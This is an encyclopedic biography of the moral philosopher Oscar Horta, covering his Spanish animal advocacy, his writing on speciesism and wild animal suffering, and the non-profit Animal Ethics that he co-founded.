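# Oscar Horta: academic career, animal advocacy and main publications

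## Animal advocacy in Spain and a doctorate on speciesism, 1993 to 2007

Oscar Horta (born Óscar Horta Álvarez in Vigo, Galicia, Spain, on 7 May 1974) is a moral philosopher at the University of Santiago de Compostela and a co-founder of the non-profit Animal Ethics. He was an activist before he had a degree, and now writes mainly about speciesism and the suffering of wild animals.

Horta credits the British psychologist Richard Ryder with coining the word "speciesism" in 1970, by analogy with racism and sexism. *What Is Speciesism?* (Horta, 2010) defines it as the unjustified worse consideration or treatment of individuals whom people do not count as members of a certain species. Someone who thinks that a chemical burn matters less in a rabbit's eye than in a human's, only because the victim is a rabbit, takes a speciesist view. The favoured species need not be the human one. *Oscar Horta*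 (Horta, Morgado and Ludolf, 2026), an interview for a Brazilian journal, discusses how people have less regard for animals that are small, plain-looking or from large populations than for other animals that are no more sentient.

Antispeciesism is opposition to such discrimination and extends to animals that nobody uses. An antispeciesist has the same kind of reason to support vaccinating wild foxes against rabies as to oppose keeping hens in cages. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that are good or bad for the one who has them. A dog that feels pain when a car hits it is sentient, but a sponge, which has no nervous system, is not. Horta asks of any being whether what people do, or fail to do, can make things better or worse for it, and he ties the answer to sentience rather than species.

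### Route into advocacy

Horta grew up by the sea, and as a small child he used to catch shrimps and crabs. One day he saw people boil them alive and heard the animals trying to get free, and he decided never to catch or eat them again. He told the story to Q and Jojo (2025) in *【豆腐国际】Vol.01 Oscar Horta(西班牙道德哲学家)*, an episode of the Chinese vegan podcast Slightly Tofu. He also refused rabbit when his parents announced that the family would be eating it, but he "never made the connection" to other animals and went on eating them.

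Horta took up social causes in his teens, and some of his friends did not eat animals. He resisted at first because he liked eating them, but then found that he had no argument against his friends' position. He doubted that he had the willpower to follow them, so he left animals out of the meals he cooked himself while still eating what other people prepared. Later he left them out when he ordered food as well, and after a couple of months he noticed that he had stopped eating them altogether. He thinks this was around 1993, and he became vegan a year later. He learned about speciesism only after that. He concluded that it harms more individuals than any injustice against humans does, and that defending animals was the most important thing he could do with his life.

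Horta had given Christian Koeder a shorter account in 2018, saying that he went vegan because he met what he saw as strong arguments for it, not because he felt empathy towards animals. His memory of the boiled crustaceans concerns a different decision. As a child, his horror led him to adopt a rule that covered only the animals he had heard in the pot. As a teenager, he wanted to keep eating meat and gave in because he could not answer his friends' arguments. The early experience may have made him readier to listen, but this is a guess, and both accounts are memories from more than twenty years afterwards. He also told Koeder that empathy can help people to respect animals, but that they don't need it to do so.

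### The Spanish groups

Horta guesses that Spain had twenty or thirty vegans in those years, perhaps a few more. He knew five or six of them, none in Galicia, and met them once or twice a year. When interviewers asked whether the isolation had bothered him, he said he had been thinking of the animals.

According to *Perfil del vegano/a activista de liberación animal en España* (Díaz Carmona, 2012), the first Spanish animal protection groups date from the 1970s, and the first nationwide abolitionist group, Alternativa para la Liberación Animal (Alternative for Animal Liberation), dates from 1985. Abolitionists want people to stop using animals, while welfarists, at the other end of the movement, accept the use and try to make it less cruel.

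Horta has been active since the mid-1990s, according to the short biography in Animal Charity Evaluators' *Oscar Horta*. He worked as an organiser and spokesperson for Alternativa, which began when he was about eleven, and for Derechos para los Animales (Rights for Animals), which started in 2002. He did not found Alternativa, and only those two roles are recorded for him at Derechos para los Animales.

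The two groups merged in 2006 to form Equanimal, based in Madrid. Its activists jumped into bullrings at the end of fights. From 2007 they also followed the hunters at a national fox-hunting competition in Galicia, using megaphones to frighten the foxes away before anyone could shoot them. In October 2007 they took seven hens from a farm of almost 100,000 birds without hiding their faces, a tactic that activists call open rescue.

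In 2012 Equanimal merged in turn with Animal Equality (in Spanish, Igualdad Animal), which had a similar outlook and also favoured dramatic protests. Animal Voices (2006) introduced a radio interview with Animal Equality activist Sharon Núñez by mentioning an abolitionist agenda and protesters who chained themselves to slaughterhouses.

By then the movement had grown beyond a few dozen people. In the summer of 2010 Díaz Carmona ran an online survey, which a vegetarian forum and ten animal organisations, including Equanimal and Igualdad Animal, passed on to their contacts. She received 637 answers, 104 of them from people who called themselves both vegans and abolitionist activists. Of these, 71% were women and 80% were 35 or younger. The sample was self-selected, so it can't be used to estimate the movement's size, but 104 people is already several times Horta's guess for the whole country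 in the early 1990s. Horta sees a drawback to this growth. He told Q and Jojo that advocates twenty years earlier were on average much more committed, because only committed people joined.

Horta has also written about this movement as a scholar. In *Defending Equality for Animals*, a chapter in *Spanish Thinking about Animals* (Michigan State University Press), Díaz and Horta (2020) treat Spain and the rest of the Spanish-speaking world together and call the movement "antispeciesist".

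### The thesis and the challenge to bioethics

Horta received his first degree, in philosophy, from USC in 1999 and his doctorate there in 2007. Luis García Soto supervised his thesis, *Un desafío para la bioética: la cuestión del especismo* (roughly, "A Challenge for Bioethics: The Question of Speciesism"). Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences. One of its central subjects is research on human beings, including who may take part, at what risk and with what consent. The same sciences also use very large numbers of animals. If speciesism is unjustified, bioethicists who examine only the human cases need to explain why they leave out the animals.

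Horta spelled out a challenge of this kind three years later in an article separate from his thesis, *La desconsideración de los animales no humanos en la bioética* (roughly, "The neglect of non-human animals in bioethics"), published in the Spanish philosophy journal *Isegoría* (Horta, 2010). He began by reviewing twelve Spanish-language bioethics journals for the years 2004 to 2008 and found twenty articles that dealt with the moral consideration of animals, eight of them centred on animal experiments. Seven journals had printed nothing on the subject. Ten of the articles came from the *Revista de Bioética y Derecho*, which has a regular section on animals, and seven more from a single special issue of the Chilean *Acta Bioethica*. Outside the *Revista*, most of the articles assumed that animal experiments were justified or argued against giving animals moral consideration.

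Horta's count is rough. He gives no total number of articles to compare with the twenty, and his five-year period excludes a special issue on the subject that the Spanish *Cuadernos de Bioética* published in 1996. He only spot-checked journals in other languages, and found no contributions on the subject in the English-language *Bioethics* and *Developing World Bioethics* over the same period. Still, it is striking that seven of the twelve journals published nothing about a practice on this scale.

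Horta argues that this neglect would be excusable if the number of animals were trivial compared with the human cases that bioethicists discuss, if experiments did not harm the animals, or if the harm had almost no moral importance. To support his charge, he has to refute all three excuses.

Laboratories in the European Union used more than 12.1 million animals in 2005, according to official figures. The official count for the United States is just over one million a year, but it excludes mice, rats, birds and fish, which make up most of the animals in American laboratories. Horta cites an estimate of 18 to 22 million for the US total, and two worldwide estimates of 115 million and 127 million a year. He compares these figures with those for abortion, which bioethicists debate constantly and which had an estimated 42 million cases worldwide in 2003.

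Horta's argument about harm depends on the animals being sentient, and he gives three kinds of evidence that they are. Injured animals cry out, grimace and jerk away much as injured humans do. Pleasure and pain are useful to any organism that can move towards what preserves it and away from what damages it, so it would be strange if consciousness had appeared only with human beings. Many animals also have pain receptors, or produce substances that dull pain in humans. Together, he thinks, these give strong reasons to regard vertebrates and very many invertebrates as conscious.

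People who accept this often add that human suffering is deeper because humans understand what is happening to them. Horta replies that understanding can either increase or reduce suffering. A patient may dread next week's operation, but she may also know that today's pain will pass. He quotes the philosopher Bernard Rollin, who argued that if animals really are aware only of the present, an animal in pain cannot hope for relief, and pain is all it experiences.

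The remaining excuse is that the harm hardly matters, perhaps because the benefits of research to people outweigh it. Horta has several answers, among them that much animal research has no medical purpose. Two others are stronger. First, anyone who weighs the animals' losses against human gains has already begun the discussion that is missing from the journals, so the weighing cannot justify its absence. Second, the same weighing applies to experiments on human subjects, which bioethicists do find morally problematic, so they need to defend treating animals and humans differently.

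People usually defend favouring humans by pointing to something that humans have, such as reason or language, or to ties of sympathy, solidarity or power between them. Horta argues that this works only if the feature is morally relevant and all humans, and only humans, have it. Small children and some people with intellectual disabilities lack the capacities, and neglected orphans and people in slavery lack the ties. Ronald Dworkin, among others, has answered that children have the potential to develop the capacities later. Horta responds that his own potential to become a mayor does not give him a mayor's powers. He adds that a girl with a terminal illness will never develop adult capacities, yet people owe her respect for the interests she has now.

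These arguments don't address people who think that being human is itself the reason to favour humans and needs no further justification. Horta puts Cora Diamond and Raimond Gaita in this group, and objects that they assume what they ought to show. A reader who shares their starting point may not find that very persuasive. But Horta doesn't need to win this dispute to charge bioethicists with neglecting animals. He borrows a point from Robert Bass that even if a human life is worth a thousand times as much as a rat's, it is not worth sacrificing 1,001 rats to save one person. Laboratories use more than a hundred million animals a year, so bioethicists could reasonably ignore the animals' interests only if those interests counted for practically nothing. Horta's larger conclusion, that using animals as resources is unacceptable in laboratories and also for food, clothing and entertainment,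 does depend on rejecting speciesism. He states it only at the end of the article, as a corollary.

### The Ferrater Mora prize

In 2007 Horta also won the Ferrater Mora Essay Prize, worth 6,000 euros, for a study of the moral philosophy of José Ferrater Mora (1912–1991), a Catalan philosopher best known for his dictionary of philosophy. The Ferrater Mora Foundation, in Pennsylvania, and the Ferrater Mora Chair of Contemporary Thought at the University of Girona awarded the prize jointly, according to the Oxford Centre for Animal Ethics' *Oscar Horta wins Ferrater Mora Prize* (2008).

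Horta's study *La filosofia moral de Josep Ferrater Mora* came out in Girona in 2008. In a review with the same title, Román Maestre (2014) describes the book as an exposition that often turns into correction. On Horta's reading, Ferrater Mora thought moral facts were real, but as cultural products that people make to adapt and satisfy their needs. He placed everything that exists on four levels (physical, organic, social and cultural) and gave human beings no privileged position among them. On this view, moral rules come from agreements between social groups. The groups have to justify those agreements and may always revise them, so not everything is permitted.

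Ferrater Mora held that life, equality and freedom are ends so basic that almost any being with an interest in how its life goes would prefer them. Horta drops equality from the list because he regards the interest in it as secondary. He adds that Ferrater Mora would have done better to explicitly name the underlying interest in having pleasant experiences and avoiding painful ones. This is very close to what Horta means by sentience.

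In the last part of the book, which is about animals, Horta argues that Ferrater Mora tied the moral consideration of animals too closely to environmental ethics in his two main books on morals, though he kept them apart in the dictionary, which has its own entry on speciesism. Horta also argues that Ferrater Mora moved too quickly from the claim that humans are not the centre of reality to the claim that they are not the centre of morality. The second claim does not follow from the first, because human interests might count for more even in a universe with no centre. Horta supplies the missing step by distinguishing moral agents, who can answer for what they do, from individuals who have interests. Only humans, and not all of them, are moral agents, but animals also have interests, and having interests is enough for moral consideration.

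## University posts and the papers on speciesism and wild animals, from 2005

In 2005, two years before he finished his thesis, Horta became a lecturer at the University of Santiago de Compostela (USC), where he joined the department of logic and moral philosophy. From 2009 to 2011 he held a research fellowship from the Spanish Foundation for Science and Technology, and he spent the first year as a visiting researcher at Rutgers University in New Jersey. He returned to USC in 2011 as a lecturer in philosophy and anthropology, and he has been a professor there since 2018. In 2025 he visited Shandong University in China.

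"Professor" here means *profesor contratado doctor*, the title under which the University of Santiago de Compostela still listed him in November 2025. It is a permanent post that requires a doctorate and a positive external evaluation. The university employs these professors on a contract, while the two higher ranks, *profesor titular* and *catedrático* (full professor), are civil service posts.

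According to USC's teaching page, Horta teaches an introduction to ethics for first-year philosophy students, a compulsory third-year course called Ethics II, an elective in bioethics, and another in applied ethics for master's students. The best known of the doctoral theses he has supervised is *Animal Ethics Goes Wild* (2016) by the Portuguese philosopher Catia Faria, who argued that people should help animals in the wild. Horta, Paula Casal and João Cardoso Rosas supervised her doctorate at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. USC's list of theses credits him with two more from 2015, Fabiola Leyton's on bioethics and animal rights and Ángel Longueira's on theories of duty, which he supervised with Joaquín Rodríguez-Toubes.

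### What counts as speciesism

Horta published his two most influential papers in 2010, during the fellowship. He still uses the definition of speciesism from *What Is Speciesism?*, with small changes. The definition does not specify why someone treats the members of other species worse. Ryder later reserved the strict sense of the word for discrimination that people defend by appealing to species itself. In that sense, a farmer who ignores a pig's pain because it is a pig is a speciesist, but one who ignores it because pigs can't reason is not.

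Horta grants that there is a sound argument for the narrow sense, but he thinks practical reasons outweigh it. A member of the Ku Klux Klan might say that he has nothing against other races as such and excludes them only because their culture is less developed. Everyone would still call him a racist. Horta argues that if "speciesism" were used differently from "racism" and "sexism", people would wrongly think it was a different kind of thing.

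Treating animals differently isn't enough to make someone a speciesist. The British philosopher Mary Midgley objected to comparing speciesism with racism because nobody can look after an animal without knowing its species, since even closely related species need different temperatures, bedding and company. Horta replies with the example of two equally ill patients, one with liver disease and one with heart disease. A doctor who cares equally about both will give them different treatments.

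He also separates speciesism from anthropocentrism, which he defines as giving worse consideration or treatment to those who are not human. A person who protects dogs and ignores pigs may be a speciesist without favouring humans over either. The definition of anthropocentrism, unlike that of speciesism, also doesn't include the word "unjustified", so it makes sense to ask whether anthropocentrism is justified. Horta argues that it isn't, and that it is therefore a form of speciesism.

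Horta thinks most people combine two views, that animals count because they can suffer and that humans count for more because they are human. Other philosophers had called positions like this "mild" speciesism. Horta rejects the label because it makes the position sound acceptable. He argues that the concern for suffering and the preference for humans are separate premises, and that the first is good but does not justify the second, which is bad.

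### Is speciesism wrong by definition?

If speciesism is unjustified by definition, nobody can defend it, just as nobody can show that a murder was legal. In 2019 the philosopher François Jaquet objected to this definition on two grounds. First, he had raters judge from the titles and abstracts of philosophy papers whether each treated speciesism as wrong by definition, and he concluded that philosophers use the word descriptively. Second, he argued that they ought to use it that way, because philosophers and the public argue about whether speciesism is justified and need a word for what they are arguing about.

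Jaquet also compared speciesism with racism. The French journalist Gaston Méry apparently coined "racism" around 1892 for his own racist opinions. In correspondence with Jaquet, Horta replied that proud racists misuse the word to try to make it respectable. Jaquet found this reply ad hoc. The history of the two words doesn't settle much, because they were coined for opposite purposes. Albersmeier points out in *Speciesism and Speciescentrism* (2021) that Ryder introduced "speciesism" in the 1970s as the name of a prejudice.

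Horta kept his position that speciesism is morally unjustified by definition, and repeated it in *¿Qué es el especismo?* (Horta, 2020), a revised Spanish version of the original paper. In *Defining speciesism*, Horta and Albersmeier (2020) argue that descriptive definitions of speciesism break its continuity with racism and sexism, and that narrow definitions leave out too much of what people do to animals.

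The definition does not settle the debate as firmly as the comparison with murder suggests. Someone who thinks that human interests rightly count for more can accept Horta's definition and deny that it applies to her. The dispute is then about whether her view is speciesist, and the arguments on each side are the same as before. Jaquet is right that this is inconvenient. Philosophers such as Carl Cohen have openly defended what they call speciesism, and under Horta's definition they contradict themselves whatever reasons they give. To solve this, Albersmeier keeps "speciesism" for the prejudice and proposes "speciescentrism" for the bare view that species matters morally. Horta already makes this distinction for the human case by pairing speciesism with anthropocentrism. With both words available, the remaining disagreement is mostly about which of the two meanings "speciesism" should have.

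Albersmeier's paper raises a harder problem for the wide definition. She imagines doctors who treat women's heart attacks badly only because the best unbiased research of their day has missed the symptoms. She would not count that as sexism, because bias did not cause it. By the same reasoning, a vet who gives fish no painkillers because careful research has found no sign of pain in them would be mistaken but not a speciesist. A definition based only on how the fish fare would class her as one.

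### The arguments from species overlap and relevance

Horta had already used the argument from species overlap against bioethicists. *What Is Speciesism?* gives it a general form:

1. A feature can justify favouring all humans over all other animals only if it is morally relevant, all humans have it and no other animals do.
2. For every capacity or relationship whose presence anyone can check, some humans lack it.
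3. So no such feature justifies favouring all humans over all other animals.

Horta finds versions of this old argument in Porphyry, Hume and Bentham. Philosophers usually call it the argument from marginal cases, a name he dislikes because it makes some humans sound less human than others. The argument depends on babies being fully human even though they cannot talk.

The argument from species overlap leaves two options open, according to *Species Overlap*, Faunalytics' summary of a paper Horta published in 2014. People can keep a criterion that excludes animals from full moral consideration and accept that humans who fail it may be treated as animals are now, which includes being eaten. Or they can drop the criterion and give animals full moral consideration. Horta relies on nearly everyone finding the first option unbearable. He is very likely right about how people would react, but their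 reaction doesn't prove that the criterion should be dropped.

The second premise covers only features that people can check. Horta says that those who appeal instead to a special metaphysical status, or to being God's chosen species, beg the question, since they point to nothing verifiable beyond being human. But a theologian who has independent reasons to believe that only humans have immortal souls hasn't assumed her conclusion, even if she is wrong.

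Jaquet (2024), in *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense*, offers an argument that does not need the empirical premise. He holds that a feature can justify discriminating only on the basis of that feature. If rationality matters, it is a reason to favour rational beings, but not humans as such, even if all humans and no other animals were rational. Jaquet rejects Horta's definition, but his argument strengthens Horta's case against this way of defending human privilege.

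The argument from relevance aims at a positive conclusion about what does matter:

1. What is morally relevant to how much a being's interests count should depend on what makes it possible to harm or benefit that being.
2. Reason, language and species membership do not make this possible. Only the capacity to be harmed or benefited does.
3. Many animals have that capacity.
4. So it is unjustified to count their interests for less because they are not human.

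The argument depends almost entirely on its first premise. The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that people would have no reason to care about animals for their own sake even if animals had interests. He ties morality to what rational agents could agree on, so for him the ability to reason matters even though a creature without it can still feel pain. Horta admits in a footnote that his conclusion holds only for those who accept the premise, but adds that many people would find themselves compelled to accept it. He returned to the argument in a 2018 paper. In its abstract, on PhilPeople, he distinguishes what is relevant to value from what is relevant to morality, and direct from indirect ways in which the second can depend on the first. These distinctions make the premise clearer, but a follower of Carruthers can still reject it. The overlap argument is more useful against Carruthers because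 it starts from his own criterion, which he must then apply to infants.

### Population dynamics and suffering in the wild

*Debunking the idyllic view of natural processes* (Horta, 2010) argues against the belief that wild animals are mostly well off if humans leave them alone, which Horta calls the idyllic view. Many people assume this even though they accept that, if what matters is whether one can be harmed, it makes no difference whether a human or a cold winter does the harm. Horta says that people picture wild animals as adult elephants, tigers or gazelles, but most animals are small and most of them die young.

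He credits the economist Yew-Kwang Ng and the essayist Alan Dawrst with noticing why. Suppose two parents have 1,000 offspring over their lives. If the population is stable, on average two reach adulthood and replace their parents, and the other 998 die earlier. Even if the population grew by 10% in each generation, only 2.2 would survive on average and 997.8 would die. A thousand offspring is not a high number, since a bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs and an American lobster about 8,500.

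Horta introduces the point with Verhulst's equation for population growth:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the number of animals, r is the rate at which they would multiply if nothing held them back, and K is the largest population that the environment can support. Growth stops when N reaches K. Biologists named two reproductive strategies after r and K. K-selected animals, such as elephants, have few young and invest heavily in each, while r-selected animals, such as most fish, amphibians and invertebrates, have a great many and invest little in each. Horta acknowledges that this is a simplification and that many animals combine the two strategies.

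He also treats K as a measure of how many young survive, when it is the number of animals an environment can support. A lake with room for ten million fish may still lose nearly all its fry. His argument doesn't need the equation, because counting births and survivors is enough to support it.

The count shows that most animals die young. Horta's conclusion that suffering outweighs happiness also requires that enough of the young are sentient when they die, that their deaths are painful, and that this pain outweighs whatever good there was in their short lives and in the longer lives of the survivors. He says that they mostly starve or get eaten, which makes painful deaths likely, and he accepts that many of them die before they can feel anything. He takes seriously the objections that many of these animals have very simple nervous systems and that the suffering is brief. He replies that the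 animals that die young outnumber the survivors by so much that suffering still outweighs happiness after allowing for both objections.

He tests this on the Atlantic cod in the Gulf of Maine. He assumes that a million adults lay two million eggs each, that one egg in ten becomes a young fish, that there is a one-in-ten chance young fish are sentient, and that each suffers for ten seconds before dying. That comes to 200 billion seconds, or about 6,300 years, of suffering every time the cod breed. He calls these assumptions extremely conservative.

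The total is enormous, but it leaves out happiness. A million adult cod live a million years between them in one year, or 100,000 years after the same one-in-ten discount for sentience. Only females lay eggs, so the figure for suffering should fall by about half, to some 3,200 years. On Horta's own assumptions, dying would have to be about thirty times as bad per second as adult life is good for suffering to outweigh happiness. That may well be true. Being eaten is presumably far more intense than swimming about, a young fish that starves takes much longer than ten seconds to die, and the lives of adult cod may not be good at all. If each young fish suffered for five minutes instead of ten seconds, the two totals would be about equal in length. But if most of the young die as eggs or newly hatched larvae, one in ten is too high. Horta later revised the estimates for an Italian version of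 the paper because he found them too moderate.

The argument is a good reason to doubt the idyllic view, but a weaker reason to believe the opposite. How much weaker depends mainly on what larvae can feel, which we can't learn from counting eggs.

Nature looks worse if death is itself a harm. Many philosophers think an animal that dies young loses the good life it might have had, even if its death is painless. In *The Problem of Evil in Nature*, Horta (2015) argues that animals have an interest in not dying as well as in not suffering. A utilitarian who counts only experiences will reject this claim, but Horta doesn't think his conclusion needs it.

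### The case for intervention

Horta says that a person doesn't have to believe suffering predominates in nature to help a starving deer. He thinks the balance matters because, if nature contained more happiness than suffering, a utilitarian would have grounds to preserve it as it is and accept that it has victims. Someone who gives priority to the worst off, as Horta is inclined to, would want to help those victims either way.

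Horta made the case at greater length in *Animal Suffering in Nature* (2017) and in a book chapter that year, where he argues that people who reject speciesism have strong reasons to help wild animals even if this conflicts with human or environmental aims. Conservationists often have such aims. In Europe they have defended killing ruddy ducks to stop them from mating with the endangered white-headed duck. In Scotland people have discussed bringing back wolves, partly so that deer would fear them and graze differently. Both measures harm individual animals to benefit a species or a landscape, and Horta argues that nobody would accept this if the individuals were human.

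Critics object that meddling with ecosystems could have disastrous effects, or that humans have no right to do it. Horta answers that humans already do it all the time for farming, mining, building and conservation, and few people protest. He adds that nobody would call it too dangerous to help humans starving in the wild. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't show that any particular intervention would work. Nobody can yet measure whether an intervention in a marsh leaves its animals better off on balance, the way a farmer who drains one can measure the resulting grain. Horta accepts that large interventions aren't feasible for now and puts discussion, research and opposition to speciesism first.

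Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka gave a more principled version of the second objection in *Zoopolis* (2011), arguing that wild animals form sovereign communities and that outsiders may help them but should not disrupt how they live. Horta replied that this argument assumes natural processes generally give the animals good lives. Respect for sovereignty is a strong reason not to intervene in a country that functions well, but it is a weaker reason when almost all of the country's newborns die within days.

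In 2023 Horta and Dayrón Terán, a colleague at USC, addressed both objections in *Reducing Wild Animal Suffering Effectively*. They start with measures people already take or could easily adopt: rescuing animals from extreme weather, vaccinating them, and reducing the suffering of animals that live alongside humans, such as city pigeons. They then discuss uncontroversial measures that might reduce the total suffering in an ecosystem. Governments have vaccinated wild foxes against rabies for decades, so it is hard to call vaccination impracticable, and few people think it is wrong.

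The reply works because the examples are modest, but this also limits it. By Horta's arithmetic, if two foxes keep having the same number of cubs and the population stays stable, on average only two of the cubs will grow up, with or without a vaccine. A fox that doesn't die of rabies may die of hunger. Vaccination can still help if rabies is the worse death, or if the foxes live longer and have fewer cubs. To reduce the suffering of the 998, someone would have to change how they die or how many are born, and the worry about unforeseen effects is most serious for changes like these.

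Horta's answer is to study the problem through welfare biology, a field Ng proposed in 1995. Ecologists already count how many wild animals survive, and welfare biologists would also investigate what makes those animals' lives go well or badly and how to improve them. In a 2020 handbook chapter, Faria and Horta argue for research into the causes of suffering and into interventions that would not do more harm than good. Horta suggests starting in cities, suburbs and farmland, where humans have already changed the environment and people are less likely to object. His most recent paper on the subject in USC's publication list, from 2026, connects wild animal welfare science with One Health, an approach that treats the health of people, animals and ecosystems as linked.

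Some of Horta's influence has come through other philosophers. Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher who was teaching at Rutgers when Horta visited, has said that he owes his interest in wild animal suffering to Horta. In September 2010, McMahan published "The Meat Eaters" in *The New York Times*, in which he asked whether it would be good if predators gradually disappeared. The essay reached far more readers than a Spanish journal of utilitarian studies could. McMahan was later one of the examiners of Faria's thesis.

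## Animal Ethics and other organisational roles, from 2012

Horta also wanted these arguments to reach people who don't read philosophy journals. In 2012 he founded Animal Ethics with Leah McKelvie, who had worked in operations at think tanks and technology start-ups, and Daniel Dorado, a lawyer who specialises in animal law. Horta later told Morgado and Ludolf that it began in 2013, probably referring to its incorporation. According to Animal Charity Evaluators' *Animal Ethics* (2017), the founders started the organisation in 2012, incorporated it in 2013 and obtained charitable status in the United States in 2014.

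Animal Charity Evaluators is a non-profit that assesses animal charities for donors. In August 2015 its research director asked Horta and McKelvie about the purpose of Animal Ethics, and Animal Charity Evaluators' *Conversation with Leah McKelvie and Oscar Horta, Animal Ethics* records their answer. They saw three gaps in the animal movement. Advocates had promoted veganism and better farm conditions but given much less attention to speciesism, which the founders considered the underlying problem. Few people outside philosophy knew the arguments against speciesism. Few organisations worked on wild animals, so there was little research on how much these animals suffer or what anyone could do about it.

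By 2026 Horta described four aims: questioning speciesism, promoting help for wild animals, considering invertebrates and other neglected animals, and considering future animals. In recent years Animal Ethics has added work on artificial intelligence. Invertebrates and future animals were not among the gaps of 2015, so they may have become separate aims later. They follow naturally from the first aim, because someone who stops treating species as a reason to care less has no obvious reason to care only about vertebrates or only about animals alive today.

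Animal Ethics tries to change attitudes towards speciesism and leaves campaigns against particular uses of animals to other groups, according to its *About us* page. The founders decided to first raise concern about wild animals and leave most of the research on how to help them until later. They told Animal Charity Evaluators that most people have never thought of life in the wild as a serious problem, and that academics, once interested, could do far more research than a small charity. They also found that audiences accepted the idea of helping wild animals more easily than veganism, because it requires less of them.

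### Website, courses and *Seantience*

The organisation's main product is its website. In 2017 it had 127 articles in six languages. Horta said in March 2026 that it had more than 2,000 pages and blog posts in 15 languages. Animal Ethics had expected the Japanese version, released in 2025, to be its thirteenth, so it has either added two more since or changed how it counts them.

Horta recommends Animal Ethics' guide, *Introduction to Wild Animal Suffering* (2020), to people new to the subject. The organisation also tries to interest academics in the subject. In 2017 it awarded its second essay prize on wild animals and was studying what researchers thought about helping these animals (Animal Ethics, 2017). Its members have given several hundred talks, including 40 in the first eight months of 2017 and more than 20 in 2025.

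Most of the teaching takes place in Brazil, where Animal Ethics has worked with universities since 2019. Animal Ethics (2025) lists eight courses for that year, on subjects such as wild animal welfare and the conflict between environmentalism and animal advocacy. The courses and an online reading group drew more than 2,000 registrations. Animal Ethics' *2026* (2025) calls these people participants, but many people who sign up for a free online course never finish it.

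In October 2025 Animal Ethics released its first documentary, *Seantience*, a short film directed by Xiana Castro. In it, scientists and philosophers explain the evidence that aquatic animals, including invertebrates, are sentient. The film won the prize for best cinematography at the International Animal and Environmental Film Festival. Animal Ethics published two reports alongside it, one on decapod crustaceans such as crabs and shrimps. Animal Ethics had held ten screenings by late November. Screenings in India, Chile and Argentina followed, according to its *Expanding the reach of our documentaries* (2026).

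Horta's first reason for working on these animals is their number. He cites an estimate that people kill 25 trillion shrimps a year, and thinks that invertebrates probably make up more than 95% of the animals killed for food. He also argues that a lack of evidence that an animal is sentient is not evidence that it isn't. This is right for animals that nobody has studied, but if a careful search finds no signs of sentience, that is some evidence against it.

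Britain's 2022 animal sentience law covers octopuses, crabs and their relatives. Horta says the scientific consensus is now that vertebrates and many invertebrates are sentient, and he cites the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. Its signatories were more cautious, seeing strong support for consciousness in mammals and birds and a "realistic possibility" of it in other vertebrates and many invertebrates. That possibility may be enough for Horta's case, since trillions of animals are at stake.

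### Money and outside assessments

Animal Ethics has always been small. At the end of 2015 it had three volunteer directors and two paid employees. In 2016 it took in $87,515 and spent $46,973. Grantable's *Animal Ethics Inc*, which compiles the organisation's US tax filings, lists annual revenue between $126,006 and $236,590 from 2020 to 2025.

According to its 2025 filing, the organisation spent $203,494, including a $60,000 grant to the Center for Reducing Suffering for books, articles and interviews on the consideration of all sentient beings. Its total assets fell from $229,937 to $38,834, enough for about ten weeks at that rate of spending. The year's deficit was only about $33,000, so most of the fall must have another cause.

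Animal Charity Evaluators named Animal Ethics a "standout charity", the level below its top recommendation, from December 2015 to November 2017. In Animal Charity Evaluators' *Animal Ethics* (2015), the reviewers tried to work out how many animals each dollar spared:

| Activity | Share of budget | Animals spared per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | 3% | 6.8 |
| Leaflets and stalls | 47% | 1.1 |
| Social media | 16% | 0.06 |

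Weighted by their shares of the budget, the rates add up to about 0.7 animals per dollar, at the low end for charities the reviewers had studied in similar depth. But the reviewers had no usable way to score the website and the research, so they counted both as zero. They also assumed that material on speciesism and wild animals had the same effect as other animal advocacy. The result is a poor measure of an organisation that isn't mainly trying to change diets, and the reviewers put little weight on it. In 2017 they decided that a new estimate would be too speculative to publish.

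The reviewers thought Animal Ethics was working on something neglected and potentially very important, and they admired how widely its volunteers had translated its material. They were less impressed by its progress. Animal Ethics was by then distributing hundreds of thousands of leaflets a year, up from about 20,000 in 2015, but it didn't measure how they affected readers' attitudes. It argued that studies of leaflets about diet didn't apply to its own. The reviewers agreed, and suggested that it survey people before and after they received a leaflet.

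Their most serious criticism was that they knew of no case in which Animal Ethics had significantly changed a programme because of evidence about how well it worked, although the organisation counted willingness to do so among its main values. This assessment is nine years old, and there is little to replace it. Charity Navigator gives no rating in *Animal Ethics Inc* because it hasn't received the data it needs.

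### Horta's present roles

Horta no longer runs Animal Ethics. Its tax filings from 2020 to 2024 list him as president, but the 2025 filing lists Olaia Freiría. In late November 2026 the organisation's published list of directors, coordinators and spokespersons included McKelvie and Dorado but not Horta. An undated biography from Animal Charity Evaluators calls him a member, and he may still be one, since the list covers only people in those roles.

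He also advises other organisations. The Sentience Institute, an American think tank that studies how societies extend moral consideration to more beings, named him as a member of its advisory board in November 2025. Universitat Pompeu Fabra listed him on the advisory board of its Centre for Animal Ethics in Barcelona in June 2026. A similar role at the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering is unconfirmed.

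### Changing attitudes or changing diets

Horta explained his view of advocacy to Q and Jojo with an imaginary choice. An advocate can get ten people to give up animal products for good, for reasons unrelated to animals, such as health. Or she can get ten other people to reject speciesism, although they lack the willpower to stop eating animals. Horta would choose the first result if the world were going to end in two months. Since it isn't, he prefers the second. He calls the first result a dead end because he thinks it will spare only the animals those ten people would have eaten. He compares the second to a snowball because the other ten will talk to people, some of whom may stop eating animals and persuade others in turn.

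Whether the snowball grows depends on R, the average number of people each convert persuades. If R is 1 or more, the numbers keep growing until advocates run out of people to persuade. If R is less than 1, the original ten will eventually lead to 10R/(1 − R) more converts. That is ten people if R is 0.5, and all of them would have to give up animal products to match the first group. If R is 0.8, it is forty people, and a quarter of them would have to do so.

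Nobody knows the value of R, and it probably falls over time because advocates persuade the most receptive people first. Horta tells advocates to stop arguing with friends and relatives who have heard the arguments and not changed, and to try someone else. People who say that eating animals is wrong may also be less convincing if they still eat them, and the friends who persuaded Horta as a teenager had stopped.

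Horta's example also underestimates the first group by assuming that they have no influence. A man who avoids meat for his heart still cooks for his family, and what he buys affects what shops stock. He also has less to give up if he later hears an argument against speciesism. But Horta is generous in assuming that nobody in this group ever goes back to eating meat.

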